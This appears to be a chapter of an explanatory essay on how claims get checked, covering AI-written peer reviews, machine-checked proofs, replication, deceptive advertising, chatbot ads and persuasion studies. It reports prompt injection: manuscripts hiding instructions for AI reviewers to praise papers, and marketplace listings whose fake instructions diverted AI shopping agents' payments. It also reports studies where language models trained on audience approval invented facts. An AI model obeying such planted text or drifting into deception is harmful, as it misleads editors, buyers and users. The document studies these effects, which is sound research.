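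Small changes in score can still decide whether a paper is accepted. The most common change was from 5 to 6 on a ten-point scale, near the borderline for acceptance. ICLR accepts about 30 per cent of papers, and of the papers that scored in the top 30 per cent before the rebuttals, nearly 20 per cent were no longer there afterwards.

When a referee raises a score, the author may have corrected a misunderstanding, or the referee may only have given in. Scores were more likely to rise after rebuttals that offered evidence than after vague ones, but the strongest predictors of an increase were the referee's original score and the other referees' scores. Many scores also changed within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have written a reply. Some referees were probably moving towards their colleagues' opinions, although Kargaran and colleagues had no control group to confirm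 this. In 2025, only about half of the referees took part in the discussion.

Authors who know their referees' identities can also put pressure on them. During the discussions for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a security flaw and released the identities of authors, referees and area chairs for many papers. ICLR (2026) received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment aimed at changing scores. The organisers reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value and asked new area chairs to infer how each discussion would have ended.

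### Reviews written by AI

A referee who gains nothing from careful checking may be tempted to let an AI system write the report. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), an analysis of ICLR 2026 reviews found that 21 per cent were entirely AI-generated and over half showed signs of AI use.

Such estimates vary widely with the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. One classified 24 per cent as fully AI-generated and the other only 5 per cent, mainly because the second put more of the doubtful cases in a category for human reviews refined by AI. For a conference with 76,139 reviews, these shares would mean about 18,000 or 3,800 AI-generated reviews. There are no verified labels to show which estimate is closer.

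The ICLR 2026 rules required authors and referees to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the output (ICLR, 2025). The organisers told area chairs which reviews two detectors had both flagged as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to consider this when judging the reviews' quality. They did not trust the detectors enough to punish anyone automatically.

ICLR could be stricter about invented references because, as in court, they are easy to check. Software compared each paper's references with databases and the web, and at least three people examined every flagged paper. The organisers rejected papers with confirmed fabrications.

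Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, referees for the 2027 conference who use AI to write or edit a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. The conference has also limited each author to 20 papers, and authors new to the field may submit only one paper that has no qualified referee among its authors. AI has made it much easier to produce something that looks like a research paper, and the organisers do not have enough experts to check every submission.

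### AI as an official reviewer

AI can also help referees openly. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system sent referees private feedback on 18,946 reviews. The system flagged vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions that the submission already answered. Of the referees who received feedback, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group.

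Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the feedback. The trial had no significant effect on acceptance rates. The system was meant to clarify existing criticisms, not to find new flaws, so the results do not show that the decisions became more accurate.

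AAAI, a general AI conference, went further and gave an AI-generated review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per review. The reviews were clearly labeled as AI-generated, gave no score, and supplemented the human reviews without replacing any.

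In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors. Only 13.8 per cent of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

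Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers, one at a time. The AAAI system identified 64 per cent of them, while a model given a single instruction to write a review identified 43 per cent. The AAAI system did best on errors of correctness (76 per cent) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45 per cent).

These rates are well above the *BMJ* referees' 30 per cent, but the two experiments used different kinds of papers and errors. In the AAAI test, an AI model created the errors and another decided whether each review had found them. The test did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that listed every conceivable objection would do well on it and leave the area chair to work out which ones mattered.

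For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment in which referees work alone, with an AI model, or with an AI model and structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading.

### Hidden instructions

Authors who expect an AI reviewer can try to manipulate it. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, identified 18 publicly posted manuscripts with instructions to AI systems hidden in white or microscopic text. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three gave a review outline, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. There may be many more cases, because authors can remove the instructions before making a paper public.

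Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for referees who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the author, when neutral ones would have caught such referees just as well. The instructions are a simple form of judge hacking, much like the comments that DeepMind's proposer learned to write to impersonate the judge.

Lin cites research in which inserted text raised the average score an AI reviewer gave from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. A referee who asks for a general review may therefore be easier to mislead than one who asks what is wrong with the paper.

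The organisers of ICML 2026 used the same technique to catch referees. One of their two policies banned AI in reviewing, and the other let referees use it to understand papers and polish their writing. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the organisers hid an instruction in every paper telling AI models to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

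The organisers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 referees who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated referees had broken the rule. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance that even one review was wrongly flagged at 0.0001. The method misses any referee who notices the instruction or rewrites the AI's text, so it mostly catches careless users. The organisers did not claim that the flagged reviews were bad. They enforced the promise not to use AI, which was much easier to check than whether a referee had read the paper properly.

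Other publishers have no common rule. Lin reports that 46 per cent of the top 100 medical journals explicitly banned AI in peer review, 32 per cent allowed limited use and 22 per cent gave no guidance.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Software can sometimes check a paper's correctness in place of a human referee. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis said that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, the language that also appeared in the debate experiments, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

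A Lean proof consists of definitions, a theorem and an argument, all written as code. A program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A dishonest author cannot get a bad step accepted through length or confident prose, so obfuscated arguments lose their advantage. The check also doesn't need an opponent with a reason to search for errors. Accepting the refutation therefore did not require a referee with the time and patience to work through it.

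People still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what the author says it does. If the code defined "exponential time" incorrectly, the program could approve a flawless proof of a different statement. But someone checking for this needs to read only the theorem and its definitions, which can be far shorter than the proof. The program also cannot determine whether a theorem is important, which is what the NeurIPS committees disagreed about.

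### Replication and agreed tests

No program can check an experiment in the same way. If researchers share their data and code, a referee can confirm their calculations, but not that they collected the data properly or that the result wasn't a fluke. To find that out, another team usually has to replicate the study with new participants or samples.

For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. The original papers had all passed peer review, and 97 per cent had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. A failed replication does not prove that the first result was false, since the second team may have been unlucky or changed something important. Still, the difference is too large for referees' approval to count as strong evidence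 that a finding will replicate.

A replication can cost as much as the original experiment, and most of the benefit goes to other researchers. This is the same problem as in the example of the ten filter companies. The original authors can also dismiss an unwelcome result by blaming differences in method, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the objection is valid.

Adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, tries to prevent such disputes. Researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each side, often with a neutral colleague as arbiter. Each side can insist on a test that its rival might fail, much as the drug companies could publish trials of each other's products. An objection to the method is also less convincing from someone who approved the method before seeing the results.

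Rivals can also collaborate on existing data. Kahneman had found that happiness stops rising with income above a certain level, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as facilitator and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. They also worked out why each earlier study had missed part of the pattern.

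A test agreed in advance does not always settle a scientific dispute. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested two leading theories of consciousness in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Proponents of both theories had helped choose the predictions, and independent laboratories collected brain recordings from 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of each theory, but neither side abandoned its theory.

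## Advertising markets

Scientific rivals can agree on a test before they see the results, but advertisers choose for themselves what to claim. Customers often judge those claims within seconds, without hearing from anyone else. Whether false claims are profitable therefore depends largely on what customers can find out on their own, and how soon.

### When advertising informs

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished between search goods and experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a coat, before they pay. They have to try an experience good, such as tinned soup, to judge it. Economists later added credence goods, such as vitamin pills, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. The water filter is a credence good for anyone who can't measure lead.

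Lying about the colour of a coat gains the seller little, because the customer will see the coat before buying it. Lying about soup may sell one tin, but a disappointed customer won't buy a second. Nelson argued in 1974 that repeat custom can make an advertisement informative even if it contains no facts. Suppose it costs $8 in advertising to win a new customer, and each tin earns a profit of $5. A customer who tries a good soup buys four tins, which earns the maker $20, but one who tries a bad soup buys only one, which earns $5. Only the maker of the good soup profits from advertising. Customers who try advertised soups will then get good ones, even if they have never thought about why.

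The argument fails if bad soup is much cheaper to make. With a profit of $9 a tin, one sale to each customer pays for the campaign. Nelson's evidence was also indirect. He found that companies spent more on advertising, relative to sales, for experience goods than for search goods. That fits his theory, but it also fits the theory that companies advertise most where their claims are hardest to check.

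### Hidden charges

An advertisement can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson asked why competitors don't expose each other's hidden charges. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book end up spending $20 on them, and these extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80.

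An honest rival could charge $100 with everything included and warn people about the first hotel's extras. But guests who hear the warning can avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis, which is an inconvenience worth $10. Including that inconvenience, the first hotel now costs them $90 and the honest one $100, so they stay with the first. The honest hotel wins no customers, even if its advertising is free and everybody believes it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

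Their general model has a mixture of guests. A share α of them are unaware of the extras, p̄ is the most a hotel can charge for the extras, and e is the cost of avoiding them. A hotel can charge p̄ and sell the extras only to unaware guests, or charge e and sell them to everybody. Hiding the charge is more profitable if

αp̄ > e

With p̄ = $20 and e = $10, hotels hide the charge if more than half of all guests are unaware of it. If competition leaves the hotels no profit, the prices are as follows:

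| | 80% of guests unaware | 40% of guests unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Price of extras | $20, hidden | $10, disclosed |
| Price of room | $84 | $90 |
| Total cost to an unaware guest | $104 | $100 |
| Total cost to an aware guest, including inconvenience | $94 | $100 |
| Price at an honest, all-inclusive hotel | $100 | $100 |

In the first column, unaware guests choose the $84 room over the $100 one because they compare only the advertised prices. Aware guests also choose the $84 room because they can keep their total to $94. To attract aware guests, the honest hotel would have to charge less than $94 for a stay that costs $100 to provide.

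A rival hotel can rebut the first hotel's advertising, and a guest could check the price of parking in a minute, but the contest is not zero-sum. When an unaware guest learns about the extras, the first hotel loses $20. The guest saves $10 of that, and the other $10 is lost to inconvenience. The rival that gave the warning gains nothing, whereas a critic in a debate would have gained the full $20.

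Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that many customers are unaware of such charges. Half the people in a British survey said they had no information about their own bank's fees for common services, and only 3 per cent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the printer. Customers learn over time, and bank customers pay fewer of these fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new charges.

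The result depends on the extras being fairly cheap to avoid and on many people overlooking them. It also concerns omissions, since the room does cost $84. A company that makes a false claim takes a greater risk, particularly if its customers will soon find out.

### Fresh snow at weekends

Ski resorts publish a daily figure for fresh natural snow, which many people use to decide where to ski. Skiers discover within hours whether the figure is accurate. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, compared 56,402 of these reports, from 437 resorts in the United States and Canada, with government data for the four winters from 2004–05 to 2007–08.

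Resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches of new snow a day, compared with 1.22 inches in a National Weather Service model that estimates snowfall at each location and 1.08 inches at nearby weather stations. The gap doesn't prove that the resorts exaggerated, because people build ski resorts where it snows a lot, and even the model may miss extra snow on a particular mountain.

Zinman and Zitzewitz therefore compared each resort's weekend snow reports with its own weekday reports. Snow falls about equally on every day of the week, but a resort has more to gain from exaggerating at the weekend, when more people ski and more of them are free to choose where. Resorts reported 0.24 inches (about 22 per cent) more snow on Saturday and Sunday mornings than on weekdays. The weather model showed a statistically insignificant weekend difference of 0.07 inches, and allowing for this reduced the difference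 in the resorts' reports to roughly 0.18 inches.

The quarter-inch average understates how much some resorts exaggerated, because it covers all days and all resorts. Snow fell on only about 30 per cent of days, and many resorts seem to have reported accurately, so those that exaggerated probably did so by an inch or more at a time. Part of the effect may have come from rounding, since at weekends resorts were more likely to report less than half an inch as a whole inch.

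Resorts exaggerated most where it was likely to be most profitable. Expert skiers care most about fresh snow, and resorts with expert slopes had a larger weekend effect. Resorts that offered a money-back guarantee, usually a refund for anyone who gave up after one run, had a smaller effect.

| Type of resort | Reported snow above the model's estimate, weekdays | Weekends |
|---|---|---|
| With expert slopes | 20% | 39% |
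| Without expert slopes | 6% | 15% |
| No money-back guarantee | 17% | 38% |
| Money-back guarantee | 10% | 18% |

A guarantee is a self-imposed penalty for lying, so it may have discouraged resorts from exaggerating. Resorts that were already honest may also have been more willing to offer one. The evidence was inconclusive on whether resorts with more competitors nearby exaggerated more or less.

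These conditions favour honesty by Nelson's reasoning, because skiers see the snow for themselves, many of them return, and resorts rarely go out of business. But a skier who finds bare ground has usually already driven for hours and bought a ticket, and until 2009 had no easy way to warn others that morning.

#### Reports from the chair lift

On 8 January 2009, SkiReport.com added a feature to its iPhone application that let skiers post conditions on the spot, for example from a chair lift. Skiers could already post comments on the website, but they needed a computer. Comments from the app appeared below the resort's official report. In the working paper that preceded the article, Zinman and Zitzewitz quote one skier who wrote that a resort claiming 15 inches of snow had received "more like 0".

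The feature was useful only where phones worked. Zinman and Zitzewitz counted a resort as having coverage if, after the launch, skiers had posted at least ten comments about it that did not mention snow quality. They added the winter of 2008–09 to their data and compared the two groups. In the six estimates in their online appendix, the weekend effect fell after the launch by 0.17 to 0.24 inches at resorts with coverage relative to those without. That is about as large as the original weekend effect.

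The same appendix reports that the weekend effect at resorts without coverage grew by 0.21 to 0.25 inches after the launch, so much of the relative fall came from these resorts getting worse. The relative fall can be attributed to the application only if resorts with coverage would otherwise have got worse too. The published article calls the results "merely suggestive", partly because other technology, such as cameras on the slopes, was spreading at the same time.

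If the application did reduce exaggeration, the model of fallible judges may explain why. Skiers who post a correction gain almost nothing from it, like referees who find an error in a paper. But they have already seen the snow and posting takes a minute, so the cost of a search, c, is close to zero, and a small motive such as annoyance is enough. Other skiers also see the correction before they decide, next to the claim it disputes.

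The working paper contains another result that the published article omits. Zinman and Zitzewitz measured visits to resorts' websites before 10 a.m. by people living within 150 miles. Across all days, each extra inch of snow in a resort's report was associated with 61 per cent more visits. At weekends, extra snow in the resort's report had no detectable effect, while extra snow in the government data had as much effect as ever, which suggests that skiers distrusted resorts' weekend reports.

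The resorts may therefore have gained little by exaggerating, which would explain how a minor change in technology could stop the practice. Their customers' scepticism still did harm, because a resort that truthfully reported ten inches on a Saturday would have had trouble convincing them.

### Customers who trust silence

Skiers had years of practice with snow reports, but people who are new to a market tend to be less suspicious. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found this in a laboratory game where one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and the other had to respond. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on how they had done.

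Suppose buyers assume that a silent seller's furnace rates 4.5 on the furnace scale from the first section. Sellers with a 5 or better prove their rating, and the rest say nothing. The silent sellers' furnaces have an average rating of 2.5, so buyers overestimate them by two points. Milgrom's chain of disclosure stops there because buyers never revise their guess.

The informed players in the experiment also predicted the other players' responses accurately on average, and those who expected more trust withheld more. Sellers can therefore profit from misplaced trust with only a realistic idea of how people react when information is missing. Feedback helps buyers correct that trust, but shops rarely tell customers what they left out.

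### What false health claims earn

Health claims are harder to check than claims about snow. A parent who buys cereal to improve a child's concentration can't tell whether it worked. Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for "Healthy" Products*, estimated how much such claims increase sales by studying what happened when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, stopped them.

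The study covered four products. Kellogg's advertised Frosted Mini-Wheats as "clinically shown" to improve children's attentiveness by nearly 20 per cent. Dannon claimed that its Activia yogurt relieved irregular digestion and that its DanActive drink helped people avoid colds and flu. Airborne's maker advertised the dietary supplement as protection against colds. Each company settled with the FTC between 2008 and 2010 and dropped the claims, while the products stayed the same.

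Rao and Wang used the purchase records of tens of thousands of American households to estimate that monthly revenue fell by 12 to 67 per cent, or $0.4 million to $3.8 million, across the four products. Sales of comparable products that customers were unlikely to switch to, such as Quaker Oats in the case of Frosted Mini-Wheats, did not drop similarly. The fall was steepest among newcomers, which for Frosted Mini-Wheats meant households that had never bought the cereal before the false campaign began, while loyal customers mostly carried on buying.

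These figures probably overstate what the claims alone were worth. Each settlement ended the advertising and produced news stories about the company misleading its customers, and some people may have stopped buying because of those stories. The four products were also well-known brands, which Rao and Wang picked from 135 FTC cases partly because their sales were large enough to measure.

Even so, the penalties look small beside the gains. Rao and Wang roughly estimate that the claim about attentiveness brought Kellogg's $105 million in revenue. The company later settled a class action for $4 million. At those figures, the extra profit covered the settlement if Kellogg's made at least 4 cents on each extra dollar of sales.

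Stopping a claim can still help customers. Rao later studied advertisements that posed as news articles to sell products such as acai cleanses and teeth whiteners (*Deceptive Claims using Fake News Advertising*, 2018). The FTC forced the fake articles to close, but the sellers' own websites stayed open, so Rao could measure how much interest the articles had created. Interest in the products fell, although some people reached them through ordinary advertisements instead. According to Chicago Booth's *When Marketers Fudge Facts, Consumers Are Taken In*, purchases on regular sites such as Amazon rose, possibly because the fake articles had been diverting money from legitimate sellers.

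A regulator doesn't need to win customers to justify an investigation, so it avoids the problem of rivals who each leave the checking to someone else. But it can't investigate everything. In July 1926, the FTC filed a complaint against the makers of a weight-loss product and the publisher of the magazine *True Romances*. A century later, FDLI's *The Hundred Years War* (2026) describes some successes against false weight-loss claims, but they are still common.

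### Rebuttal by competitors

Competitors can answer a false claim with their own advertisement. Since the 1970s, American regulators have encouraged companies to name their rivals in advertisements. European Union law permits comparisons if they are objective and concern verifiable features. This rule favours the kind of evidence that helped judges in the debates about stories hidden from them.

Unlike a rebuttal in a debate, a comparative advertisement may never reach the people who saw the original claim, and the advertiser has to pay for every viewer. Other companies also benefit. Simon Anderson, Federico Ciliberto and colleagues, in *Push-Me Pull-You* (2016), studied American television advertisements for painkillers and found that an attack on one brand substantially helped other brands that had not paid for it.

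A competitor can also sue. In the United States, it would mainly use the Lanham Act, which covers false statements about a company's own products or someone else's. The Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that whoever sues must have suffered harm to their sales or commercial reputation. Misled customers therefore can't use the Act and must rely on other laws, such as state consumer protection statutes.

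Suing is slow and expensive. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, and a case that goes to trial can cost each more than a million dollars. If a statement is literally false, courts generally presume that it deceived people. If it is true but misleading, the competitor suing usually has to commission a survey to show that customers misunderstood it. Vague boasts are mostly exempt. In 2000, an appeals court overturned Pizza Hut's victory over Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." It held that the slogan alone was an opinion, and that Pizza Hut had not shown that Papa John's misleading comparisons affected what people bought.

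Even a simple fact can take years to litigate. Coca-Cola sold a juice with the words "Pomegranate Blueberry" prominent on the label, though it contained only 0.3 per cent pomegranate juice and 0.2 per cent blueberry. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued in 2008. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in 2014, and a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016. A company with good reasons to expose a rival can still deceive its own customers. While the case was under way, the FTC ruled that POM had made deceptive claims about its juice and heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

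American companies can also complain about a competitor's advertising to the National Advertising Division, an industry body, which is cheaper than going to court. There, the advertiser must show that it had a reasonable basis for its claims, whereas in a Lanham Act case the competitor must prove that a claim is false or misleading. Shin's argument about courts favours putting the burden on the advertiser, who is more likely to have the evidence. Compliance is voluntary, but the Division can refer companies to regulators if they refuse.

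All of these remedies work better against a public claim that stays the same. A competitor can record a television advertisement and show it to a court, but may never see one that an AI system writes for a single reader.

### Advertisements in AI chatbots

Several AI companies have sold ads in or beside their systems' answers. Microsoft began in 2023 with the chatbot that became Copilot, and Google places ads around the AI summaries in its search results. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Perplexity, an AI search company, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in 2024 but later phased them out over concern that users would stop trusting its answers. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would not carry ads.

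When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, it put them below the answers, in a separate area labelled "Sponsored", and promised that they would not influence the answers. The label shows users who paid for the message. In a policy statement on disguised advertising, the FTC explains that people usually give a message more or less weight once they know its source. The agency has taken action against advertisements disguised as news stories, book reviews and television programmes.

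It is easy to check whether a chatbot labels its ads, but hard to check a promise that advertisers don't influence its answers. If it recommends a particular water filter, the user can't see what it would have recommended without the advertising contract. For most users, an unbiased answer is therefore a credence good, meaning that they can't judge its quality even after using it. An outsider could ask the chatbot the same questions thousands of times and look for bias towards sponsors, but would still have to distinguish favouritism from good reasons to recommend a popular product.

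People may also fail to notice an advertisement that is part of the answer. Brian Jay Tang, Kaiwen Sun and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) with a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. Each of the 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Participants had trouble detecting the advertisements and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they considered it manipulative and intrusive.

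The researchers built that chatbot, and its advertisements were harder to spot than ones in a separate box below an answer. Still, the ratings suggest that users' immediate reactions would not discourage a company from blending advertisements into answers. A competing filter company could not reply either, because the user is talking only to the chatbot that made the recommendation.

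## Language models trained to win customers, voters and followers

A company that advertises with a language model can record which messages people respond to and train the model to write similar ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) tested whether such training makes a model deceptive. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to turn Amazon product descriptions into sales pitches, congressional candidates' biographies into campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts. They always instructed the model to stay true to its source.

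The model wrote two versions of each text, and a simulated audience of 20 people compared them. GPT-4o mini played all 20, each from a short character sketch, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character wrote thoughts about the two versions and then chose one.

El and Zou used two training methods. The first taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience had chosen, including the reasoning that led to it. The second also taught the model to predict the audience's written comments, which, unlike votes alone, can show what worked in a pitch.

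Each trained model then competed against the original model on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. In El and Zou's summary of the results, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

### What the percentages measure

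The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so the 6.3 per cent gain means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests with the original. The increases in deception are instead percentages of a low starting rate. On social media, the share of posts with disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, which is about three more posts in every hundred.

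The bargains for sales and votes also combine results from different training runs. The table shows what happened within single runs.

| Task, model and training | Contests won against the original | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, imitation | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, imitation and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
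| Votes, Qwen, imitation | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Votes, Llama, imitation and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, imitation and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, imitation and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The evidence is weakest for sales. GPT-4o labelled each set of texts three times. In two of those rounds, it found exactly the same rate of deceptive pitches before and after the training that produced the 14.0 per cent figure, so the whole increase came from the other round. The social media result was much more consistent, at 1.6 to 1.8 per cent in every round before training and 4.7 to 4.9 per cent afterwards.

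The labels were fairly crude. For sales, GPT-4o judged whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American law. Read literally, this measures whether the pitch condones deception, not whether its claims are true. Posts and speeches counted as disinformation if they contained any figure missing from the source. This rule flagged a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. It would also flag a correct figure that the source left out, and it would miss an invented claim without a number.

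People checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 88. Half the examples in that sample were positive and half negative, whereas GPT-4o flagged only about 2 per cent of sales pitches. At such a low rate, even a slight tendency to flag honest pitches would distort the results, and the sample had only ten negative examples for sales, too few to measure that tendency.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man who lives in a city. As before, the trained models won more often, and deceptive marketing and populist language increased. But election disinformation stayed the same on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four runs.

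### Approval without a rival

The deception that GPT-4o labelled cannot account for most of the models' success. Even if the trained Qwen model had won every contest in which its post contained disinformation, it would still have needed to win 55 per cent of the rest to reach its actual win rate. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. Training seems to have made the texts more appealing in several ways, which sometimes included inventing facts.

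Nothing in the set-up discouraged made-up claims. The simulated customers saw two pitches but not the product description, so an invented claim that a watch case was made of silicone sounded as good as a true one. Nobody could tell them that the description never mentioned silicone. In terms of the model of fallible judges, no rebuttal reached the judge, so honesty had no advantage.

The model also had no real rival during training. It produced both versions, and the audience's choice between them only served to score its work. A monopolist that trained a model on its customers' approval would create much the same incentive. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on the approval of people who can't check claims than about competition. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train a model with and without an opponent that can answer it. Kenton and colleagues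 did this in mathematics, where the critic reduced judge hacking.

The gain in popularity did carry over to real people. In 925 choices, 38 people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56.2 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. Like the simulated customers, these people saw only the pitches. El and Zou suggest that training on real users might produce less deception, because people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

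Developers can refuse to provide this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Persuasion by volume

In a conversation, the audience can at least ask questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models that tried to change their minds. Another AI model checked 466,769 of the persuading models' claims against the web and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. The researchers compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

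The most effective instruction was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
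|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Llama models send the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Llama models learn to imitate persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Imitation was the exception. It made the Llama models more accurate but not measurably more persuasive. El and Zou used a similar imitation method that usually increased deception, so the method alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

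False claims were probably a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across the experiments, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that false ones made a model more persuasive. A model that puts more facts into a conversation may just end up including less reliable ones.

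The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. People who talked to the most persuasive systems therefore heard roughly three times as many accurate claims as in the average conversation, and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

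### Against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who argue professionally or competitively. Their 56 elite debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

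The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters included more facts in their messages, but the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and reply as slowly as the debaters did. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation on average.

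AI systems also raised more money than professional canvassers did. People who talked with an AI system gave Save the Children an average of 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people in a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had run fundraising for the charity raised the average by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

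Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Rewarding a system for persuading these listeners would therefore do little to discourage doubtful claims.

Each listener heard only one persuader, either a human expert or the AI, so the experiments resemble consultancy and cannot show how well an opponent would have exposed the false claims. An opponent given the same amount of space might have had to leave most of the 37 claims unanswered, because refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it.

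### AI systems as customers

Some people now let AI agents shop for them. An agent can compare hundreds of listings without getting tired, so it might judge them more carefully than its user would. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where AI agents ordered restaurant meals or hired contractors for their customers. Other agents represented the businesses, and the buying agents could question them before paying. When the buying agents started with a good shortlist, some models came close to the best possible purchases.

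The researchers then added dishonest descriptions for some businesses, including fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and text posing as instructions to the buyer's AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant, although the fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to mislead, and the fake instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

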